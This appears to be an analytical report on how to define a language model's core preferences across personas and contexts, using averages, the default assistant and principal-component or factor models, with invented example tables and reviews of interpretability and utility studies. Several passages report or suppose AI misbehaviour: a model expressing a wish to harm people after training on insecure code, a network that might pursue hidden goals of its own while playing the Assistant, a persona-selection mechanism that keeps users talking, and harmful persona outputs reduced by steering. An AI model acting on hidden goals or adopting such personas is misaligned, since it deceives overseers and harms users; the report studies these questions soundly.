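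The item effects, and the interactions within each context, must also average zero across items, which settles the remaining constants. Taking the weighted average of a column now gives

$$\sum_c p_c y_{cj} = m + t_j.$$

The left side contains only observed cells and stated weights. Its average over items is $m$, and subtracting $m$ leaves $t_j$, so exactly one list of item effects meets the conditions. In factor terms, this is the zero-average condition that Cui and Xu impose, except that contexts may have different weights.

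A table with invented numbers shows the effect of the weights. A company uses the same model in a coding tool and a companion app, and the first two rows give the model's utilities for three tasks in each.

| | Debug a program | Talk through a break-up | Write an advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Companion app | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Item effect, equal weights | 1 | 1 | −2 |
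| Item effect, 80% coding tool | 1.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Item effect, 80% companion app | 0.4 | 2.2 | −2.6 |

All three versions of the core are correct for their weights. Debugging is worth 3 more than the advertisement in every version, because that gap is the same in both products. But the versions differ on whether the model prefers debugging a program or talking through a break-up. With equal weights the two tasks tie, although the model clearly prefers one to the other in each product.

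Changing the weights from $p_c$ to $p'_c$ changes the effect of item $j$ by $\sum_c p'_c d_{cj}$, where $d_{cj}$ are the interactions computed under the old weights. Without interactions, every choice of weights therefore gives the same core. With interactions, the change can't exceed the share of weight that moves between contexts multiplied by the range of that item's interactions. In the table, moving 30% of the weight to the coding tool lowers the effect of the break-up task by 1.2, which is 0.3 times a range of 4. An analyst can report this limit beside the core to show how much the choice of weights could matter.

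### The case for averaging

The best argument for the average is that people who ask what a model prefers usually want to know how it tends to choose across the situations they care about. A company that runs a model in a million conversations, for example, has little use for its preferences in just one. The weighted average also has the smallest expected squared error of any single profile when used to predict the profile in a context drawn at random with those weights. Averaging also reduces noise, because chance errors in different rows partly cancel.

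Researchers already average over conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options in a question. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option comes out as indifferent, which seems right. Their *Utility Engineering* makes large claims about what the models value. From the choices of 18 open and 5 proprietary models over 500 outcomes, they concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Linear probes on the models' activations predicted these utilities more accurately in larger models. They also computed exchange rates between goods by fitting a curve to the utilities of different amounts of each good. For GPT-4o, one atheist's life came out roughly equal to the lives of ten Christians.

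To check whether such results depend on the wording, the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the variations mentioned earlier in language, typing, phrasing, option labels and preceding text. In a further test, they tracked GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes over ten stages of a growing software log, and the utilities barely drifted.

These checks support averaging over wording, because when profiles are nearly identical their average is close to each of them. They only weakly support a core that belongs to the model in any wider sense. None of the five checks assigned a persona, so the paper's "value systems" are those of the default assistant. Mazeika and colleagues also used random utilities as their baseline, which is a low bar. Their outcomes range from a gift of ten dollars to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and a model would rank such extremes the same way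 in almost any two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates shift across writing tasks, which suggests that finer comparisons are less stable than the overall correlation.

A correlation between contexts also indicates how much of a profile the average captures. Suppose that the interactions of different contexts are unrelated to one another and to the item effects, and that item effects have variance $V_t$ and interactions plus noise have variance $V_d$ within each context. The expected correlation between two contexts is then

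$$\frac{V_t}{V_t+V_d}.$$

If two translations correlate at 0.95, the item effects account for about 95% of the variation among items in each. Among the seven personas that Gilg and colleagues studied most closely, the highest correlation was 0.51, so the item effects account for about half of the variation at most.

### Averages over personas

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a decomposition of this kind for models playing police officers. Yost and colleagues used situational judgment tests, each describing a situation at work and offering six reasonable courses of action, one for each trait in the HEXACO model of personality (honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness). Each persona had a demographic profile, a life history and one of eight characters, such as the "Tough Cop" or the "Reciprocator". They collected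 five responses for every pairing of persona and scenario, and kept the most common one.

Scenario differences explained 38.9% of the variance in these responses and persona differences explained 3.75%, leaving 57.3% unexplained. The persona share was small but larger than expected by chance (p = 0.002 in a permutation test that shuffled the persona labels).

The 3.75% covers only the context effect, a tendency to shift every item the same way, so it doesn't show that the persona hardly matters. In the invented table above, context effects account for only 6% of the variance, but the two products have opposite favourites. Such disagreements are interactions, which this study counts in the 57.3%. Yost and colleagues acknowledge this and call their persona share a conservative lower bound. They also argue that the 57.3% isn't mostly noise, because only 5.3% of the pairings had a tie for the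 most common response. This is suggestive, but a response can be the most common with three occurrences out of five and still not be very stable. Keeping all five responses in the decomposition would have separated the interactions from the noise.

If the personas' interactions are unrelated, the shares imply that two personas would correlate at about 0.40 across scenarios (38.9 divided by the sum of 38.9 and 57.3). But the shares may depend on an arbitrary coding. Yost and colleagues stored the six traits as the numbers 0 to 5 in alphabetical order. Given the trait proportions they report for the personas, these codes would have a variance of about 2.37, very close to the total of 2.40 in their decomposition. If the decomposition used these codes, a switch from agreeableness to openness counted as a squared difference of 25, and a switch from agreeableness to conscientiousness counted as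 1. Another numbering would then give different shares, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

Better evidence on ordinary personas comes from research that uses language models as stand-ins for survey participants. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed four public datasets in which a model answered questions on behalf of real people, usually with a description of each person in the prompt. They separated the average human answer to each item, the *item mean*, from each person's departure from it. In a collection of 18 studies with 133 suitable items, GPT-4.1's average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.774, but its predictions explained only 4.4% of the variation in individual departures. Across the four datasets, that percentage ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

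The personas did have some effect. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant with the predictions the model had made for somebody else, the 4.4% fell to almost nothing. With an empty persona the figure was 0.1%, and with demographic details alone it was 2.2%. But GPT-4.1's answers varied much less than people's, with a typical spread on each item 63% as large. The answers a model gives under many ordinary personas therefore stay fairly close to a common profile, which resembles the average human one.

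An advocate of the average could welcome this result, since it suggests that an average can forecast an individual case well. Ahn and colleagues even found that predicting the item mean for everybody beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 100. But participants in one dataset answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and stable differences between them made up 61.2% of the variance in departures from the item means. Most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions. So a profile can predict respondents well on average and still miss most of what any one of them consistently prefers. A core profile could likewise predict responses well on average across the contexts it was computed from and still miss most of what the model consistently prefers in any one of them.

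The 0.774 correlation also leaves it unclear what such an average measures. A model that answers as a retired nurse from Ohio may be predicting what she would say. Averaged over a thousand such personas, its answers could be an estimate of public opinion, and a good estimate would resemble the human average whether or not the model had any preferences of its own. The correlation is equally compatible with a model that has typical human preferences and expresses them in every role. Survey answers given under personas can't distinguish these explanations, which is one reason to examine what the model prefers without an assigned persona.

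### The case for the default assistant

To build a chatbot, developers first train a network to predict text, which enables it to continue a document in the voice of almost any character. They then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, a stage called post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On their account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

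One reason to treat the default row of the response matrix differently from the rest is that developers deliberately shaped the Assistant's preferences, and users meet those preferences unless they ask for something else. The model can also play a villain for the length of a conversation if prompted, because its training text contained villains. Averaging the Assistant's preferences with the villain's would be like averaging an actor's opinions with those of every part she has played. This analogy favours the default only if the Assistant is the actor and not another part, which is the point in dispute.

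Marks and colleagues support their account partly with the way models generalise from narrow training. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests may also express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the training is evidence about the Assistant's character, since someone who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. The broader change disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, as the account predicts, because complying with such a request isn't a sign of malice. Preferences therefore seem to be grouped by character.

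Their experiment most relevant to a shared core used text that the Assistant does not write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability problem about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which swapped the tasks and the sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred as the Assistant. The base model, before any post-training, stayed near 50%.

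Post-training had evidently produced preferences that show up in the user's turns as well as the Assistant's. This favours the view that the core is the default assistant, because such preferences seem less like part of a role the model is playing. However, the experiment didn't assign the model a contrary persona. A villain persona might well have preferred tails, and the weak pull towards the assistant that Gilg and colleagues found in their probes gives no reason to rule this out.

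Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe several alternatives that bear on the anchor. At one extreme, the network has no goals and only runs the characters, as an operating system runs programs. No further preferences would then lie behind the Assistant's, and it would be natural to report the default row, as long as the analyst attributed it to the character and not to the network. At the other extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. The default row could then misrepresent the network's preferences, and an analyst couldn't tell this from the row itself.

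Marks and colleagues suggest an intermediate possibility, in which post-training might create a simple mechanism that selects which character to play, for example whichever one keeps the user talking, even if none of the characters has that goal. Such a preference would show up in when each persona appears, so neither the default row nor any average of fixed rows could reveal it. They consider the current observations, including the coin flips, too weak to decide between these possibilities.

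### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* is named after the gap between the same two anchors in a model's activations. The researchers instructed three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses. Another language model judged whether each response adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the acceptable ones to get a vector for the role. They collected the same number of responses from the default assistant.

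The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the vectors from responses that fully adopted a role. In this report's terms, it is the default anchor minus the average anchor, computed from activations instead of preferences. The definition uses only the labels "default" and "role", not how much variance the direction explains. The axis's cosine similarity with the first principal component of the role vectors was above 0.60 in every layer of all three networks and above 0.71 in the middle layer (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles).

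This is a good way to handle an anchor, because the analyst picks it for a stated reason and then checks it against something that could have come out differently. The check was not fully independent, however, because the first component of the PCA had already given the researchers the idea for the axis. The agreement is also partial, since a cosine of 0.71 means that only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component. That is still a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine near zero.

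The researchers also tested the axis by intervening on it. Prompts that assign a harmful persona produced harmful responses between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end reduced that rate significantly. A gentler version, which acts only when the activations fall below a set point on the axis, cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The axis therefore affects behaviour, but the first principal component worked about equally well for these purposes, so the interventions don't show which of the two directions is the right one. The researchers recommend the difference of averages because the first component of some other model might not correspond to the assistant at all.

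Part of the structure seems to predate post-training. The same responses produced nearly identical principal components in the version of Gemma without post-training. Steering models of this kind along the axis made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. If post-training picked out an existing region, the default is the model's own in the sense that developers selected it, which is a weaker claim than that they built it from scratch.

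### Which contexts to average

The usual objection to the average is that it depends on who chose the contexts. Adding ten villains, or ten near-copies of one mathematician, would shift it towards those roles. "The Assistant Axis" uses 275 roles that the researchers developed with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Its average role therefore depends on the list that a few researchers and a language model produced, and it gives the leviathan the same weight as the consultant.

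Advocates of the average reply that the analyst should declare a target population and weight the contexts to match it. Mazeika and colleagues give an example elsewhere in their paper, where they tried to replace a model's political preferences with more representative ones. They drew profiles of imaginary citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, including age, occupation, income and state of residence, and had a language model vote on each question as each citizen. They then retrained the model to match the share of votes each option received. Even readers who doubt the simulated citizens can see which population the average refers to and dispute that choice.

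Declaring a population of contexts makes the core well defined, but only relative to that population. The company in the invented example would have one core for its coding customers and another for its companion app, and could not say which was the model's. An advocate of this view can accept that, since a claim about what a model tends to prefer is always incomplete until the contexts are specified. The weights also don't have to match how often each context occurs. An auditor who worries about rare but catastrophic requests might give the villain far more weight than its share of conversations. The resulting profile would reflect the auditor's priorities and would no longer be the best forecast of an ordinary conversation.

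Even when its weights are declared, an average may not describe the model's preferences in any context. If a model prefers debugging to discussing break-ups in one product and has the opposite preference in another, an auditor told that it is indifferent between the two tasks would be wrong about both products. This problem gets worse the more preferences vary with context, so the average is most informative when contexts already agree, which is also when the choice of anchor matters least. The contexts in a study may also not be a fair sample of the declared population, depending on how the researcher found them.

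### One default prompt or several

The default anchor avoids the argument about weights but rests on a single row. Any chance error in that row goes straight into the core, and so does any quirk of its wording. Asking the same questions again removes the first kind of error and leaves the second. Suppose that sampling error has variance $\sigma^2$ in each measurement of an item, and that differences between equally neutral prompts add variance $\tau^2$. If the researcher uses $N$ prompts and measures the item $R$ times with each, the variance of the default core's value for that item is

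$$\frac{\tau^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2}{NR}.$$

With $\tau^2=0.09$ and $\sigma^2=0.16$, measuring five times with one prompt gives a variance of 0.122, while measuring once with each of five prompts gives 0.05. Repeating a single prompt more times cannot bring the variance below 0.09.

The remedy is to average several default prompts, as the researchers did for the Assistant Axis. They used four neutral instructions, such as an instruction to respond as itself, and one condition with no system prompt. This addresses the complaint about noise, but it also brings the default view closer to the average-context view. The default core becomes an average over a declared population of neutral prompts, and someone has to decide which prompts count as neutral, although even a neutral prompt has effects of its own. Mathematically, the default anchor was already the two-way model with all the weight on one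 row. The two views disagree about which weights to use and why. Advocates of the default would say they weight contexts by whose preferences the responses express, not by how often the contexts occur.

The default can also change during a conversation. The researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. Conversations about coding and writing kept the model's activations in the Assistant's usual range, while those that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI moved them towards the role-playing end. The latest user message predicted well where the next response would fall on the axis. Anthropic's summary of the research describes the models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant. These experiments measured activations, not choices, so preferences may move less. But almost all preference studies ask their questions at the start of a conversation, and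 a default core measured there may not describe the same assistant ten turns into a conversation that resembles therapy.

### When the two anchors agree

The factor equation gives the exact condition under which the choice between these anchors makes no difference. Without noise, the profile of context $c$ is $b+B_2a_c$, where $a_c$ lists its weights on the deviation directions. Write $a_0$ for the default assistant's weights and $\bar a=\sum_c p_c a_c$ for the weighted mean over all contexts. Then

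$$b_{\text{default}}-b_{\text{average}} = B_2(a_0-\bar a).$$

If no deviation direction is a combination of the others, this difference is zero only when $a_0=\bar a$, meaning that the default has exactly the average weight on every direction. In the earlier example with the cynic and the evil character, the default's weight was 0 and the average was −2, so the default and the average gave different cores.

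The default usually belongs to the population over which the analyst averages. If its own weight is $p_0$ and the other contexts have a mean of $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$, the gap becomes

$$a_0-\bar a=(1-p_0)(a_0-\bar a_{\text{rest}}).$$

If the default assistant handles 90% of the relevant conversations, the average context is only a tenth as far from the default as the average of the other contexts is. Someone who weights contexts by ordinary use can therefore often ignore the choice between the two definitions of the core. The choice matters much more when a study gives equal weight to each of many deliberately varied personas, as most studies do.

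The condition clearly fails in the activations behind the Assistant Axis. Along the first principal component, the direction in which the roles differ most, each model's default assistant was just 3% of the range from one end, whereas the average role would be in the interior. On the next nine components, the default was at least 27% of the range from either end.

Choices can differ in the same way. Yost and colleagues compared their police personas with the same model given no persona. Both chose the conscientious option most often, in 56% of scenarios for the average persona and 58% for the default. The default chose the option representing honesty and humility in 32% of scenarios, compared with 21% for the average persona, and the agreeable option in 4%, compared with 12%. All eight character types chose honesty and humility less often than the default did, so any weighted average of their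 rates would also be below the default's. Yost and colleagues suspect that their rates were lower because the model associates police work with authority more than with humility.

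## The view that the core is the strongest factor

The average and the default assistant are both weighted sums of the rows, with weights the analyst sets in advance. On the strongest-factor view, the weights come from the data instead, and the core is the single profile that best reproduces the response matrix when the profile can be strengthened, weakened or reversed in each context.

### Weights derived from the data

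To find this profile, the analyst applies the PCA criterion with a single component and leaves the matrix uncentred. Each context then has one weight $w_c$ and each item one value $f_j$. For any fixed list of weights, the best profile is

$$f_j=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,y_{cj}}{\sum_c w_c^2}.$$

A context with a large weight therefore contributes more to the core, and one with a negative weight contributes with its sign reversed. The same formula, with contexts and items swapped, gives the best weights for a fixed profile. Alternating between computing the profile and computing the weights leads to the solution from almost any starting point.

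The solution is also the first term of the *singular value decomposition*, which writes a matrix as a sum of one-factor tables whose weights and profiles are at right angles to one another. Each of these tables has a size, called its singular value, and the sizes $d_1, d_2, \dots$ run from largest to smallest. The first factor accounts for a share

$$\frac{d_1^2}{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots}$$

of the sum of squares of all the cells. If $d_1$ is strictly larger than $d_2$, only one profile achieves this share, apart from its sign and its overall length. The analyst then has no rotation to choose and no anchor to defend.

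The best argument for defining the core as the strongest factor is that this factor summarizes the data compactly. A matrix of 16 contexts and 500 tasks has 8,000 cells, while one profile of 500 task values and its 16 context weights take only 516 numbers. If those numbers reproduce nine tenths of the matrix, an auditor who can examine only one profile should examine that one.

This definition also handles differences in intensity better than the equal-weight requirement does. A bored persona, for example, might have utilities that are all half of the default assistant's, so it ranks every item the same way but cares less about the differences. The strongest factor describes both contexts exactly, with weights of 1 and 0.5. A model that gives the core the same weight everywhere needs a deviation direction, even though only the intensity has changed. Free weights also help when a researcher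 fits each context separately and can't be sure that the utilities have the same unit.

### From general intelligence to benchmark scores

The idea goes back to Spearman, who proposed a general factor, *g*, in 1904 to explain why scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first principal component usually explains 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. He also reports that when researchers independently assembled different sets of tests, the general factors they found correlated above 0.95. This is probably the best evidence for taking such a component seriously, because it shows that the factor is not just an accident of which tests were chosen.

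The general factor in test scores may not be a single ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations arise if each test draws on many small processes and different tests draw on overlapping sets of them. Krakauer therefore separates *psychometric g*, a statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it. The same distinction applies to a core profile, because personas could agree broadly if one set of preferences drives them all, or if each inherits a different but overlapping collection of small dispositions.

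Researchers have since repeated Spearman's analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took scores on 12 tests from a public repository and removed near-duplicate models, which left 591 models. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

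This 66% is the average squared loading on the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's final model, not the share of variance explained by a principal component. They had expected four abilities under a general one, but that model gave impossible negative variances, and a model with one factor fitted poorly. They settled on a *bifactor* model, in which every test loads on the general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also load on a second one, and they allowed correlated errors within three pairs of tests. They suggest that the general factor is stronger than in humans partly because the tests are more reliable, and they concede that the narrow range of tests may have inflated its strength. They leave open whether the factor measures intelligence or only achievement.

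Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Some of that came from newer models being better at everything. After he removed each benchmark's linear trend over release dates, the share fell to 77%.

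Krakauer then analysed each period separately. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for models from the following six months and 64% for later models, which include the first trained to reason at length before answering. On all five benchmarks, it fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. He attributes the fall to laboratories abandoning a common recipe and specialising.

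The samples are very small, with eight, seven and four models in the three periods on the four-benchmark set. A permutation test, which shuffles each benchmark's scores to see how large a component chance would produce, confirmed a first component wherever he could apply it and never confirmed a second. He could not apply it to the last period. The test also checks only whether a general factor exists in a period, so it can't show that the factor's share fell from one period to the next. Saturation could produce a similar fall, because a benchmark on which every model scores near the maximum can't correlate strongly with anything.

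The component's direction changed as well as its share. Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and measured the angle between successive first components. On the five-benchmark set, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees, while on the four-benchmark set no model turned it by as much as one degree. So although the first component is unique for a given table, adding a single row can change it. In a response matrix, that row would be another persona.

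After removing the first component, he also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks had turned negative, with a mean of −0.24. He concludes that, beneath the general factor, models gain one capability at the expense of another. Arithmetic alone would produce most of this. His first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal loadings, so it is close to their plain average, and what remains for each model must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science, may still be informative. But an analyst who removes the strongest factor from a response matrix should expect preferences for the remaining items to seem to conflict, even if no conflict exists.

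### A strong factor that reverses

All these studies look for a dimension along which respondents differ, and a weight on such a dimension may take any value. The strongest factor therefore need not be present in every context, as a core must be. The earlier example with the default assistant, the cynic and the evil character illustrates this. The squares of its twelve cells add up to 46, and the first uncentred factor accounts for 43.1 of that, or 94%. Its weights in the three contexts are in the ratio 1 : 0.73 : −0.36. The next table gives the values that this factor alone predicts, with the actual values in brackets.

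| Context | Weight | Help with maths | Write a poem | Console a friend | Write an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 1 | 3.12 (3) | 0 (0) | 0.82 (1) | −3.94 (−4) |
| Cynic | 0.73 | 2.27 (2) | 0 (0) | 0.60 (1) | −2.87 (−3) |
| Evil character | −0.36 | −1.12 (−2) | 0 (0) | −0.30 (1) | 1.42 (1) |

The factor describes the assistant and the cynic well. For the evil character it reverses every preference, even the preference for consoling a friend over writing a poem, which all three contexts share. This happens because the evil character has a negative weight in the formula for the profile. Its dislike of maths help therefore counts as evidence that the core likes maths help, and its liking for consoling a friend counts as evidence against the core liking that.

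A profile with the same weight in every context can account for at most 18 of the 46, or 39%, and the average profile, $(1,0,1,-2)$, achieves this. The strongest factor reaches 94% only because its weights can differ between contexts. The 94% measures how well one pattern describes the table when contexts may reverse the pattern's sign, so it does not by itself show that there is a dominant core.

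The choice of contexts affects this core at least as much as it affects the average. Suppose the study includes ten copies of the evil character instead of one. The first factor still accounts for 86% of the sum of squares. But when it is scaled so that the default assistant has a weight of 1, the factor's value for consoling a friend changes from 0.82 to −0.83, even though no context's preferences have changed and all of them value consoling at 1.

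The factor's sign is also a problem. It can be arbitrary if the factor only describes differences, but if the factor is the model's core, flipping the sign turns a core that likes maths help into one that likes insults. With ten evil characters, ten of the twelve contexts favour the core that likes insults. An analyst can choose the sign by requiring a positive weight for the default assistant, but this again gives the default a special role, which the strongest-factor view was supposed to make unnecessary.

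The choice of which item to set at zero also affects the result, because the factor is fitted to squared distances from zero. If maths help is set at zero instead of the poem, the first factor's share rises to 96% and the weights become 1 : 0.69 : −0.55. The usual remedy is to subtract each row's mean across items, which removes the effect of the reference item. The rows in the example already average zero, so the first factor's share remains 94%.

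The reversal can't happen if every pair of rows has a positive correlation and each row averages zero. A theorem by the mathematician Oskar Perron implies that all the weights on the strongest factor then have the same sign. The pattern of positive correlations is Spearman's positive manifold, with contexts in place of tests. If the analyst also gives every row the same variance and all the correlations are equal, the weights are equal too, and the strongest factor is the average. With 16 contexts that all correlate at 0.5, it would account for 53% of the sum of squares. That is a much smaller share than the 94% for the factor that reverses, even though the contexts have this profile in common.

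The condition fails in Gilg and colleagues' data, where the evil persona's preferences correlate at −0.15 with the default assistant's. The weights could still all be positive, but checking this requires computing them. Anyone who proposes the strongest factor as a core should therefore publish the weights beside the profile. If the weights are positive and similar, they support calling the factor shared, whatever percentage of the variance it explains.

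### What centring removes

Most software for PCA centres the columns first, which removes the average profile from a response matrix. For the example, the steps are as follows:

1. The column means are 1 for maths help, 0 for the poem, 1 for consoling a friend and −2 for the insult.
2. Subtracting them leaves $(2,0,0,-2)$ for the default assistant, $(1,0,0,-1)$ for the cynic and $(-3,0,0,3)$ for the evil character.
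3. PCA finds one component, $(1,0,0,-1)$, with weights 2, 1 and −3. It accounts for 100% of what is left.

Consoling a friend now has a value of zero in every row, because every context valued it equally. The sum of squares splits in the same way for any matrix with $C$ contexts:

$$\sum_c\sum_j y_{cj}^2 \;=\; C\sum_j \bar y_j^{\,2} \;+\; \sum_c\sum_j (y_{cj}-\bar y_j)^2.$$

Here $\bar y_j$ is the mean of item $j$. In the example this is 46 = 18 + 28. Centring removes the 18, which is the whole contribution of the average profile, so the software then reports percentages of the 28.

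If all three characters valued the poem at 100, the 28, the component and its weights would all stay the same. Therefore, no component of a column-centred matrix can be evidence for a preference that all contexts hold equally, however much variance it explains.

Many analysts also *standardise* the columns, dividing each by its standard deviation so that every item has the same variance. This makes a core even harder to find. If contexts almost agree on an item, the remaining variation may be mostly noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. If they agree completely, the standard deviation is zero and analysts must drop the item, even though such items are the strongest candidates for the core.

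### A dominant dimension in questionnaire scores

The 47.1% component that Plisiecki and colleagues found in the questionnaire scores of 50 models looks like strong support for a common factor, so it matters how they produced those scores. For each of the 45 questionnaires, they kept the models that had answered every item, dropped items that those models all answered the same way, and extracted factors from the rest. When those models outnumbered the items, they used factor analysis with an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate; otherwise, they used PCA. They kept only the first factor and used its values as weights to sum each model's standardised answers into a score.

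They then standardised the scores across models, so that a long questionnaire would not count for more than a short one, and ran a PCA on the table of 50 models and 45 scores. The first component was broad, since 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it above 0.5 in absolute value. The second accounted for 12.0% of the variance and the third for 6.8%. Only two models had fully answered the questionnaire on ways of coping, so the researchers filled in its other 48 scores with the average.

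Plisiecki and colleagues specify that the 47.1% refers to these summaries and not to the answers themselves. The first component's share of variance can be much larger for summaries than for answers. For example, if 1,350 items, close to the number in their analysis, all correlate with one another at 0.1, their first component accounts for 10% of their variance. If the same items are grouped into 45 questionnaires of 30 items each, summing each questionnaire averages out what is specific to single items. The 45 totals then correlate at 0.77, and their first component accounts for 77% of their variance, even though the answers are the same. Readers can therefore learn little about a core from a share of variance unless they also know what the analyst summed beforehand.

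To interpret the component, the researchers analysed the wording of the items. This linked the component to bodily symptoms and emotional distress, though wording predicted only about 7% of the variation in the items' correlations with it. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human would, the variance between models fell by about 61%. This fall would be expected if the models disagree under a neutral prompt partly because some will claim experiences and others won't, since describing a typical person requires no such claim. A score that emphasised the items with the largest reductions correlated at 0.86 with the component, but some agreement is unsurprising because both used the same neutral answers.

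The most independent evidence came from three psychology students, who rated 300 items without seeing any model's answers. Items about inner life tended to go with one end of the component and socially desirable items with the other, and each link held after adjustment for the other ratings. Social desirability had the larger coefficient (−0.41, against 0.23 for inner life). Together, the six properties the students rated explained 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. Plisiecki and colleagues tentatively attribute the component to post-training that makes models agreeable and discourages them from presenting themselves as human. They acknowledge that this idea has difficulty explaining why models from one company can be far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3.

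Even a complete interpretation of the dimension would describe only how models differ from one another, because each of the 50 rows is a separate model under one prompt. A model's position on the dimension may also change with the prompt. Under a third prompt, the models answered as themselves, using whatever in their own processing came closest to the human experience in question. The researchers applied the item weights from their 0.86 score to these answers, and the resulting ranking of the models correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking under the neutral prompt. A study of one model's core would need many such prompts for the same model, with the item means kept in the analysis.

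### Axes of expressed values

Conversations with users show how the same model responds in many contexts. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) applied dimensionality reduction to 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, with equal numbers from three Claude models and twenty languages. The researchers took the 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had identified in the responses of earlier Claude models and merged them by hand into 339 broader ones. A Claude model marked each value as present or absent in each conversation.

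Four axes summarise which values tend to occur together:

- *Deference vs. Caution* runs from accommodating the user to guarding against harm.
- *Warmth vs. Rigor* runs from encouragement to accuracy.
- *Depth vs. Brevity* runs from explaining at length to doing only what the user asked.
- *Candor vs. Execution* runs from admitting uncertainty to delivering a polished result.

Together they account for 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder, this is the variation that remained after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Because of these controls, the axes describe how responses differ between conversations with similar requests. Otherwise, an axis from warmth to rigor might mostly separate requests for comfort from requests for criticism. The controls are the right choice for comparing Claude models, but they also remove some of what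 someone studying contexts would want to examine, because the task is one of the main ways contexts differ.

These results give little support to the view that the core is the strongest factor. All four axes together explain only 15% of the remaining variation, so the first explains less than that, and no single axis could replace the table. The low share doesn't prove that Claude's values are less organised than the answers of the fifty models, because marks for single values in single conversations are noisy and nobody has summed them into totals, as the questionnaire study did.

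The axes also can't show what all the conversations have in common, because they reflect only the variation around each value's average frequency. Huang and colleagues gave transparency as an example of a value that appears consistently across contexts. In the later analysis, it is among the strongest contributors to two of the axes, at the rigorous end of one and the candid end of another. The two findings are compatible, since a value can be frequent in every kind of conversation and still be more frequent in some than in others.

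Anthropic places each Claude model on an axis by its average position, measured in standard deviations from the mean of all the conversations. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 leans towards deference by 0.14, Opus 4.6 leans towards deference by 0.09, and Opus 4.7 leans towards caution by 0.24. With equal numbers of conversations from each, these positions imply that the choice of model accounts for about 3% of the variation along this axis, and nearly all the rest is between conversations with the same model. Because zero is the mean of this sample, each lean is relative to the other models, and Sonnet 4.6 might still express caution more often than deference. If all three models guarded against harm to the same degree in every conversation, harm reduction would not appear in the axes at all.

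## The view that structure in the data can identify the core

The average, the default assistant and the strongest factor each pick out a core using a rule that the analyst could have chosen differently. A more ambitious approach replaces the rule with a hypothesis about how preferences vary. For example, a villain persona might change a model's preferences about harm but not its preference for mathematics. If enough hypotheses of this kind are true, only one set of factors fits both the hypotheses and the response matrix. Unlike an anchor, a hypothesis can be false, and the data can sometimes show that it is.

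### Zero restrictions and the bifactor model

The simplest hypothesis of this kind is that some context weights are exactly zero. Psychologists often use a version called the *bifactor model*. *A semiparametric approach to mixed outcome latent variable models* (2014) applies it to cognitive tests and defines it as a model in which every test reflects a primary factor and usually at most one secondary factor. If we replace tests with contexts, the primary factor is the core, which affects every context, and each secondary factor is a deviation direction that affects only one group of contexts.

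An invented table has two such groups, technical personas and hostile ones.

| Context | Help with maths | Write a poem | Console a friend | Write an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Mathematician | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Cynic | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Villain | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

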